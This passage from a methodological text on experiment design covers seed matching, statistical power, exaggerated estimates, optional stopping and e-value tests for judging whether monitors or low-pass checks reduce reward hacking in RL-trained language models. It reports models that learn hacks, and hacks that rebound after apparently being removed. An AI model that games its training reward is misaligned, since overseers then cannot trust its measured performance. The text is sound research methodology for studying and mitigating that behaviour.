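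Sharma treats matching as losing no precision when the correlation between paired runs is zero, which is nearly true with 22 seeds but not with three. Three matched pairs leave two degrees of freedom, while six unmatched runs leave four. To be significant at the 5% level, the average difference must therefore be 4.30 standard errors from zero with matching, compared with 2.78 without it. If the arms vary equally, three matched pairs give a narrower interval than two separate groups of three only when the correlation is above roughly one half. In de Winter's simulations, three pairs had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of two standard deviations only if the correlation was above 0.8.

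Matching seeds made almost no difference in the low-pass comparison. Late hacking was close to zero in every low-pass run, so there was almost no variation for a shared seed to cancel. A matched t-test on late hacking gives a p-value of 0.010, and so does Welch's test, which ignores the matching and allows the arms to vary by different amounts. Matching will often help this little when a mitigation is very effective.

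### Why matched runs drift apart

Sharing a seed also does little if the two runs soon diverge. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a neural network, changed one slightly, and trained both with the same data and random numbers. For image classifiers starting from random weights, changing a single weight at the start reliably led to a different final network. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training.

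Pre-trained models were generally far more stable, though more pre-training made them less stable on some language tasks. Copies that diverge can also end up performing equally well, so Kwok and colleagues' results don't show that matched runs will have unrelated hacking rates.

In reinforcement learning, runs can also diverge because each model learns from its own answers. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the shared seed determined which problems the runs saw but not how the models answered them. In another matched pair from the study, the two runs' answers differed even at the first step. Once one run has reinforced a hack and its partner has penalised it, their later answers differ even more. The order of the problems may still matter, but its effect can be small compared with the differences that have built up between the runs.

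Poorly organised code can also break the match. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two agents that share one seed for everything but have networks of different sizes. Setting up the larger network uses more random numbers, so the two simulations draw different numbers from the start of training. Giving each part of the experiment its own random-number generator fixes this. A mitigation that randomly selects answers to check also needs its own generator, or it may change the order of the problems.

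It also helps to know which source of variation is largest. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* trained eight seeds on each of three independently collected batches of data. In all three settings it studied, the training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. Most of the rest came from the choice of batch and from variation that neither batch nor seed explained. Matching only the training seed could have cancelled very little of the variance there, but giving both arms the same batches might have helped more.

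### Six runs from one checkpoint

Starting every run from a checkpoint that already hacks removes a major source of chance, because the hack no longer has to be discovered during training. This probably made the results more consistent across seeds, which is part of why three pairs could give such a low p-value.

The experiment shows that low-pass checks can remove an established hack from this model within about ten steps, but it doesn't test whether they would stop a model from learning the hack. They might, since the first hacks to appear would often be on hard problems where few answers pass. Random checks might also do better at prevention than at removal, because they would have fewer hacks to counteract. Testing prevention would require runs that start before any hacking appears.

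Runs from a single checkpoint give a sample size of one for any claim about checkpoints in general. If the benefit of low-pass checks varies between checkpoints with variance τ², and between runs from the same checkpoint with variance σ², then an average over n pairs from one checkpoint has variance τ² + σ²/n, and adding seeds reduces only the σ²/n term.

Results from the study hint that τ² is large. Low-pass checks starting from the step-80 checkpoint, with a smaller budget that covered a fifth of passing answers, cut late hacking to 0.1% and 0.3% in two seeds. When the checks started from step 120 with the same penalty and budget, late hacking was 31% in the only seed. Moving the starting point by 40 steps made far more difference than changing the seed, perhaps because the hack had spread by step 120 to problems where most answers pass, which low-pass checks reach last.

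Li and colleagues also tried the comparison with a different model and on a different task, the number puzzles from *Countdown-Code*. Late hacking was 50% in the one seed they trained with random checks and 0.1% with low-pass checks. A second model and a second starting point make the result more convincing than three more seeds from the original checkpoint would have.

Forty steps is a short run from which to conclude that hacking is gone. In one run with a much heavier penalty and a budget of a tenth of passing answers, Li and colleagues saw hacking fall to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, then climb to 10.2% by the last five steps. When they continued training with a fresh optimiser, hacking reached 44.9% within ten steps. Hacking did not rebound in the low-pass runs in the main comparison, but nobody has trained them for longer.

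## How many runs a comparison needs

A team can work out before training starts whether an experiment is large enough to be worth running. Suppose a training recipe leads to hacking in about 60% of runs, and the team wants to know whether a monitor reduces that rate. The team has to choose the number of runs per arm and a statistical test, and decide what to do if the result is unclear.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained ten agents with identical settings to control a simulated robot, split them into two groups of five, and got a p-value of 0.0016 for the difference between the groups. The p-value was probably so low partly because the test compared whole learning curves, whose points are not independent. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds from the error rates a researcher is willing to accept.

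### Calculating the power

For counts of hacked runs, no simulation is necessary. Hasselblad and Lokhnygina give the exact formula, which adds up the probabilities of all the results that would be significant:

Power = Σ δ(a, b) × C(n₁, a) pᵃ(1 − p)^(n₁−a) × C(n₂, b) q^b(1 − q)^(n₂−b)

The sum covers every possible pair of counts (a, b), where a is the number of hacked runs out of n₁ in the baseline arm and b is the number out of n₂ in the mitigated arm. The true hacking rates are p and q, and δ(a, b) is 1 if the result is significant under the test and 0 otherwise. This team counts only results that favour the monitor.

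With five runs per arm, the sum has only three terms, because Fisher's two-sided test is significant only for 4–0, 5–0 and 5–1 (baseline count first). If the monitor cuts hacking from 60% to 10%, the probabilities are:

- 4–0: 0.259 × 0.590 = 0.153
- 5–0: 0.078 × 0.590 = 0.046
- 5–1: 0.078 × 0.328 = 0.026

The power is the total, 22%. Most teams would want a monitor that prevents five hacks in six, but this experiment would miss its effect almost four times out of five. Even if the monitor stopped all hacking, the power would be only 34%, because at least four of the five baseline runs would have to hack for the experiment to detect the effect.

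The table gives the same calculation for other cases, with Boschloo's unconditional test for comparison. The last column uses the conventional target of 80% power.

| Hacking left by the monitor | Test | Power, 5 per arm | Power, 10 per arm | Runs per arm for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fisher | 34% | 83% | 10 |
| None | Boschloo | 34% | 95% | 8 |
| 10% | Fisher | 22% | 47% | 17 |
| 10% | Boschloo | 22% | 66% | 13 |
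| 30% | Fisher | 8% | 12% | 49 |
| 30% | Boschloo | 8% | 25% | about 42 |

The figure of 42 comes from a large-sample approximation, and the other entries are exact. With five runs per arm, the same results are significant under Boschloo's test as under Fisher's, but with ten, 4–0, 6–1 and 7–2, among others, are significant only under Boschloo's. Switching to Boschloo's test has no downside and reduces the number of runs needed to detect a cut to 10% from 34 to 26.

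As in Fay and Hunsberger's example, adding a run can lower the power of Fisher's test. If the monitor ends hacking, power falls from 34% with five runs per arm to 23% with six, because a result of four hacking runs in one arm and none in the other is significant with five runs per arm but not with six. With nine per arm, power is 73%. Fay and colleagues warn in their software manual that such drops can interfere with an automatic search for the right sample size. Boschloo's test doesn't have this problem here. Its power rises from 34% with five runs per arm to 54% with six.

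For a score that varies smoothly between runs, the usual formula is n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ² runs per arm, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes 16 runs per arm, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes 99. Hacking rates usually vary much more between runs. If each run ends up hacking either always or never, and 60% of runs hack, the standard deviation is 49 points, and by the same formula it would take almost 100 times as many runs to detect the same difference.

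### Why a lucky result exaggerates

When an underpowered experiment does reach significance, its estimate is too high. With five runs per arm, the smallest observed reduction that can reach significance is 80 percentage points. If the true reduction is 50 points, from 60% to 10%, the significant estimates average 84 points. If it is 30 points, they average 83, almost three times the true reduction.

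Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the *exaggeration ratio*. For normally distributed estimates, it is only about 1.12 when the power is 80%, but it becomes a problem when the power falls below 50%. They also calculate how often a significant result has the wrong sign, which mainly matters when the power is below 10%. This is a minor worry in the team's experiment, because even if the monitor only halves hacking, fewer than 1% of the significant results would show an increase.

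One of their examples is a survey that found that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter (p = 0.015). Other research on sex ratios suggests that any real difference is well under one point. Even if it were one point, a statistically significant result from this survey would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

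A team can easily base its next plan on an exaggerated estimate. Suppose that in a pilot experiment, four of five baseline runs hack and none of five runs with a monitor do. If those were the true rates, seven runs per arm would have 85% power under Fisher's test, but if the true rates are 60% and 10%, the power is only 26%. The replication will then probably find no significant difference, and the team may wrongly conclude that the pilot was a fluke. Gelman and Carlin recommend basing the assumed effect on outside evidence. They also warn against planning for the smallest effect worth having, since the true effect may be smaller still. That warning fits psychology better than this case, because a team that would only adopt a monitor that prevents most hacking can reasonably plan for a large effect and accept that it will miss small ones.

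*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a reply to Gelman and Carlin, argues that exaggeration ratios do not help much in designing or interpreting a study. It recommends instead estimates that correct for the bias, or the *critical effect size*, which is the smallest observed effect that would be significant. For five runs per arm, this is the 80 points above. Calculating it doesn't require guessing the true effect, and it is probably the more useful number to put in a plan. If a team finds it implausible that its monitor would reduce hacking by 80 points, five runs per arm are too few.

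### Planning for onset times

If the team plans to use a log-rank test, its power depends mainly on the number of hacked runs in the two arms together. *Schoenfeld's formula* gives the number needed. With equal arms and d hacked runs, the log-rank statistic is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of ln(θ) × √(d/4), where θ is the hazard in the mitigated arm divided by the hazard in the baseline arm. For 80% power in a two-sided test at 5%, the mean has to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard deviations from zero, so

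d = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/(ln θ)² ≈ 31.4/(ln θ)²

A comparison needs 66 hacked runs if the mitigation halves the hazard, 17 if it cuts the hazard to a quarter, and 6 if it cuts the hazard to a tenth.

The total number of runs must be larger than the number of hacked runs, because some runs never hack. If 60% of baseline runs hack by the end of training, 40% do not. A mitigation that halves the hazard would raise that 40% to √0.4, or 63%. On average, 48% of runs across the two arms would hack, so getting 66 hacked runs would take about 137 runs. Fisher's test on the counts would need roughly 160 runs to detect the same effect. Using the timing of hacks therefore saves some runs, but a small experiment would still have too few.

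ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *The Safe Logrank Test*, explain the two assumptions behind the formula. The hazard ratio has to be close to 1, and the share of runs still at risk in each arm has to stay roughly constant. Both fail for a very effective mitigation tested on a few runs, since each hacked run noticeably shrinks the baseline arm. For a one-sided test and a hazard cut to a tenth, the formula asks for 5 events, but their simulations needed 6 or 7.

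An exact calculation shows a similar problem for the two-sided test. Suppose there are nine runs per arm, six of the 18 hack, and the monitor cuts the hazard to a tenth. The exact log-rank test is significant if the first five onsets are all in the baseline arm, or if the fifth is the only one of the six in the mitigated arm. The probability of one or the other is 62%, so the test's power is well below the 80% the formula gives. For plans with fewer than about 20 hacked runs, simulating the experiment is safer than relying on the formula.

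### What the runs cost

The 325 runs by Deng and colleagues, which took about 9,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor, here an Nvidia A100), are a useful guide to the computing cost. A run of Qwen3-4B took about 49 GPU-hours on average, and one of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B took about 13. At 49 GPU-hours per run, the options for a team training the larger model are:

| Plan | Runs | GPU-hours |
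|---|---|---|
| 5 per arm | 10 | 490 |
| Cut to 10%, Boschloo, 80% power | 26 | 1,270 |
| Cut to 10%, Fisher, 80% power | 34 | 1,670 |
| Cut to 30%, Fisher, 80% power | 98 | 4,800 |

The processor time per run depends heavily on the hardware and training setup, and Wong and colleagues needed far less of it for each run of the same model.

Ten runs take 490 GPU-hours and have a 22% chance of detecting the cut to 10%, while 26 runs take 2.6 times as many GPU-hours and have an 81% chance. The smaller experiment therefore uses more GPU-hours per successful detection, and the effects it detects are exaggerated. Using a small model also reduces compute. On Qwen3-0.6B, the 98 runs needed to detect a halving of the hacking rate would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, although the result might not carry over to larger models.

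### Choosing a recipe that nearly always hacks

The 60% baseline makes the team's experiment much harder because four of ten baseline runs stay clean on average, and a clean baseline run shows nothing about whether the monitor works. If the team can find a recipe that produces hacking in 95% of runs, and the monitor again prevents five-sixths of it, about 16% of the mitigated runs will hack. Fisher's test then has 72% power with five runs per arm, up from 22% with the original recipe, and 83% with seven. The team would need 14 runs in total instead of 34.

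Longer training or harder problems could raise the baseline hacking rate. Deng and colleagues also found that hacking tends to start earlier when the model generates more answers to each problem, because a rare hack is then more likely to appear and be reinforced. However, generating more answers increases the compute each run needs.

When almost every baseline run hacks, a specialised test can further increase the power of a comparison with very few runs. The manual by Fay and colleagues includes one called the *boundary-optimized rejection region* test, designed for vaccine trials in which researchers expose volunteers to malaria and expect everyone in the control group to catch it. The test reserves its permitted false positives for results in which every control fails. With four runs per arm, a test could count the mitigation as effective if all four baseline runs hack and at most one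 mitigated run does. Its one-sided false positive rate would be at most 2.3%, whatever the shared hacking rate. Fisher's test would require that no mitigated run hacks. If the baseline always hacks and the mitigated model hacks in one run in six, allowing one mitigated run to hack raises the power from 48% to 87%, with eight runs in total.

This rule loses power if the team's expectation is wrong, because a single clean baseline run makes success impossible, even if no mitigated run hacks. If the baseline hacking rate is 95%, the power is about 72%.

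A recipe with near-certain hacking may also give a different result from the recipe the team cares about. A monitor might work when a model discovers the hack occasionally but fail when every run discovers it early. Success under the harder conditions is some evidence that a mitigation would work under milder ones, but a mitigation that fails under the harder conditions might still work under the milder ones. Using a recipe with near-certain hacking is therefore easiest to justify when the team wants to know whether a mitigation can work at all.

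### Unequal arms

With a fixed total number of runs, the more variable arm should get more of them. For hacking rates of 60% and 10%, the variances are 0.24 and 0.09, so the best ratio is √(0.24/0.09), or about 1.6 baseline runs per mitigated run. Splitting 20 runs into 12 baseline and 8 mitigated lowers the variance of the estimated difference by only about 5% compared with ten in each arm.

The gain in power under Fisher's test is larger than this suggests, from 47% to 54% (when the one-sided p-value is doubled). But eight baseline runs and 12 mitigated ones also give 54%, even though the extra runs are in the wrong arm. Most of the improvement comes from the limited set of p-values that small tables allow. With equal arms, relatively few p-values are possible, and the largest one below 5% is often far below it. Unequal arms happen to allow some that are closer to the threshold. Changing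 the test helps more than rearranging the runs, since Boschloo's test has 66% power with ten runs in each arm.

### Simulating power from recorded runs

If the team has records of earlier runs, it can estimate the power of almost any design, including ones with onset times, collapsed runs or unusual stopping rules. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw the planned number of baseline runs at random from the records, with replacement.
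2. Draw the mitigated runs in the same way, then apply the assumed effect, such as making five-sixths of the hacked runs clean or doubling every onset time.
3. Cut every run off at the planned number of steps.
4. Apply the planned test and note whether it is significant.
5. Repeat several thousand times. The share of significant results is the estimated power.

The estimate depends on the records used to set the baseline rate. If the 60% baseline comes from six hacked runs out of ten, the exact 95% interval for the true rate is 26% to 88%. Across that range, with ten runs per arm and a monitor that ends hacking, the power of Fisher's test could be anywhere from 9% to almost 100%. It is sensible to repeat the calculation with a pessimistic baseline rate, such as 45%, to check whether the plan still looks acceptable.

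When the planned recipe is new, the simulator built by Deng and colleagues could supply the runs instead. The real runs needed to fit it took about 133 GPU-hours, and it then generates further runs on ordinary processors with negligible compute. But power depends on the spread of onsets as well as the typical onset, and the simulator predicts the spread less well. Its average error for the median onset was less than half that of five real runs, but for the step by which 20% of runs have hacked, its error was only slightly lower than theirs (0.079 against 0.083 on the paper's measure). Simulated runs can help to plan an experiment, but they can't be added to its results, because they contain no information about what the monitor does.

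### Adding runs after looking

Suppose the team ignores all of this, trains five runs per arm, and gets three hacked runs in one arm and none in the other. The p-value is 0.167, so the team adds a few more runs and tests again, repeating this until the result is significant and then publishing. Each extra test increases the probability of getting a significant result by chance, even though each step seems reasonable.

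For normally distributed data, testing at the 5% level after each equal-sized batch of runs gives an overall false positive rate of about 8% with two batches, 14% with five and 19% with ten. With no limit on the number of tests, a mitigation that has no effect will eventually pass one. Fisher's exact test has a false positive rate below 5% in small samples, but this only delays the problem. Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2021), in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, confirm by simulation that the test no longer guarantees its false positive rate when researchers keep testing as the data arrive. They also cite a survey in which more than 55% of psychologists admitted to adding data until the results looked good.

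Choosing which seeds to report has a similar effect. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) measured this with image classifiers in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*. They used differentially private training, which adds random noise so that the finished model reveals little about any individual training example. The noise also makes results vary more between seeds. They trained a classifier with 500 seeds at each of several noise levels, then simulated a dishonest researcher who takes ten of these runs at random, reports the best three as a new method, and compares them with three random runs reported as the baseline. Both sets come from the same method, so every significant difference is a false positive.

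Over 1,000 repetitions, a paired t-test found a significant improvement 14% of the time for ordinary training and 15% to 19% of the time for private training. A common rule of thumb counts the new method as better if its average minus its standard deviation is above the baseline's average plus its standard deviation. This rule was wrong much more often, 35% to 40% of the time. Eight years earlier, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* had criticized the common practice of reporting only the best few trials.

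Few teams would cheat this openly, but a team might bias the comparison less deliberately by rerunning a mitigated seed that "looks broken" because it hacked, while leaving the baseline seeds alone. Adding runs after seeing the results is more defensible because every run stays in the analysis. The only problem is that the ordinary p-value is valid only if the number of runs was fixed in advance, and a test that allows for several looks at the data solves this.

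### Planned looks

A *group-sequential* design sets the number and timing of the looks in advance and chooses thresholds that keep the overall error rate at 5%. ter Schure and colleagues describe the two best-known versions. *Pocock's* design uses the same threshold at every look, which Pocock later considered unsuitable. The *O'Brien–Fleming* design requires very strong evidence at early looks and approaches the ordinary threshold by the last one. In one of their examples, a fixed-size trial needs 195 events to detect a 30% reduction in the hazard. With ten looks, the O'Brien–Fleming design needs at most 205 events and Pocock's at most 245, and both may stop much sooner.

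A more flexible method, *alpha spending*, divides the 5% false-positive rate over the planned total amount of data instead of over a fixed list of looks. These methods usually rely on normal approximations, which are unsuitable for ten or twenty training runs, but the exact calculation is easy enough with so few runs.

Suppose the team plans to look after five runs per arm and again after ten, using Fisher's two-sided test at 5% both times. If the monitor does nothing, the first look gives a false positive at most 2.1% of the time and the second at most 1.3%. The overall rate cannot exceed their sum, about 3.4%, so this plan needs no correction. If the monitor cuts the hacking rate from 60% to 10%, the plan has 51% power, compared with 47% for a single look at the end, and the team can stop at the first look 22% of the time. The team can also raise the p-value threshold at the second look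 to 0.06, which increases the power to 59% and keeps the overall false positive rate below 5%.

The team can also plan to give up early, which saves more computing when most ideas don't work. For example, it might stop if the monitor arm has at least as many hacked runs as the baseline after five runs per arm. If the baseline rate is 60%, this rule would end 63% of experiments on useless monitors at the halfway point. About 6% of the time, it would wrongly abandon a monitor that cuts hacking to 10%. Giving up can't produce a false positive, so the thresholds for success don't need to change.

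The weakness of all these designs is that they fix the maximum number of runs in advance. If the result is promising but not significant at that maximum, the team can't add more runs without breaking the guarantee.

### Tests that are valid whenever the team stops

Turner and colleagues developed a test that doesn't need a maximum number of runs. It replaces the p-value with an *e-value*, which works like the money held by a bettor who starts with 1, bets against the hypothesis of no effect, and reinvests everything after each bet. If the monitor has no effect, the bets don't make money on average, so the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check after every pair of runs and declare success as soon as the e-value reaches 20. The false positive rate stays at or below 5% however often the team checks and whatever its reasons for stopping.

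The bets need a guess at the two hacking rates. Suppose the team guesses p = 60% and q = 10%, whose average is 35%. It trains one run in each arm and multiplies the e-value by the probability of each outcome under the guess, divided by its probability if both rates were 35%:

| Run | Hacked | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60/0.35 = 1.71 | 0.40/0.65 = 0.62 |
| Mitigated | 0.10/0.35 = 0.29 | 0.90/0.65 = 1.38 |

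A pair of runs multiplies the e-value by 2.37 if only the baseline run hacks, by 0.85 if neither run hacks, and by 0.18 if only the mitigated run hacks. If the monitor does nothing and runs in both conditions hack at the same rate r, the expected multiplier for a pair is (0.62 + 1.10r)(1.38 − 1.10r). Its maximum is exactly 1, when r is 35%, so the e-value is not expected to grow at any shared hacking rate.

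For three of five against zero of five, the e-value is 2.37³ × 0.85², or 9.7, which is encouraging but not enough. The team can add a sixth pair without penalty. Four of five against zero of five gives 27, which passes at the 5% level. This test is one-sided because the guess has a direction. The equivalent of a two-sided test at 5% would require an e-value of 40. Four of five against zero of five falls short of 40, although it is significant under Fisher's two-sided test. The e-value standard is stricter because it has to stay valid whenever the team stops.

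The test needs few extra runs on average. If the guess is right, the logarithm of the e-value grows by about 0.30 per pair on average, so reaching 40 takes roughly 14 pairs, though an unlucky experiment may take much longer. Boschloo's test needs a similar number, 13 per arm, for 80% power. In simulations by Turner and colleagues, the e-value test needed about as many observations on average as Fisher's test with a fixed sample size, even without a specific guess, and considerably fewer with an accurate guess about the effect size. A bad guess slows the test down but doesn't increase false positives. The team can also start from a vague prior and refine the guess as results come in, provided that each bet uses only earlier pairs.

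Turner and colleagues' real example is a Swedish trial that compared inducing labour at 41 weeks and at 42 weeks of pregnancy. The researchers stopped it early, after six stillbirths among 1,379 women in the later group and none among 1,381 in the earlier one. Fisher's one-sided p-value is about 0.015, but this assumes the researchers had planned from the start to stop at those numbers. Turner and colleagues found that an e-value would have justified stopping after the same number of stillbirths, without that assumption.

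E-values from separate experiments can be multiplied, even if the first result was the reason for running the second. If another laboratory repeats the comparison and gets an e-value of 3, the combined e-value is 9.7 × 3, or about 29. The team should still report an estimate of the effect, but an ordinary confidence interval is no longer valid after repeated looks at the data. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner and Grünwald, 2022) provides intervals for the difference between two rates that remain valid after repeated looks.

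ter Schure and colleagues apply the same idea to onset times. Each time a run starts hacking, their test multiplies the e-value by the probability that the onset would occur in that arm under an assumed hazard ratio θ, divided by the probability under no effect. With *a* clean runs left in the baseline arm and *b* in the mitigated arm, the multiplier is (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + θ*b*) for a baseline onset and θ times that for a mitigated one. If θ is 0.1 and there are five runs per arm, the first three onsets, all in the baseline arm, multiply the e-value by 1.82, 2.00 and 2.29, for a total of 8.3. A fourth baseline onset would bring it to 23. The calculation is exact for any number of runs, unlike the chi-squared version of the log-rank test.

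This version suits a lab that trains all its runs side by side, because the lab can track the e-value during training and stop every run once the evidence is strong enough. The lab then doesn't have to finish those runs or start any more, but it won't learn whether the clean runs would have hacked later.

For the team with the 60% baseline, the choice of test depends mostly on whether the budget can grow. If the team has 1,270 GPU-hours and can't get more, 13 runs per arm with Boschloo's test give it an 81% chance of detecting a monitor that cuts hacking to 10%. If it can start with 500 GPU-hours and ask for more when the results look promising, it should plan to use e-values from the first pair, because it has to make the guess that the bets are based on before it sees the results.
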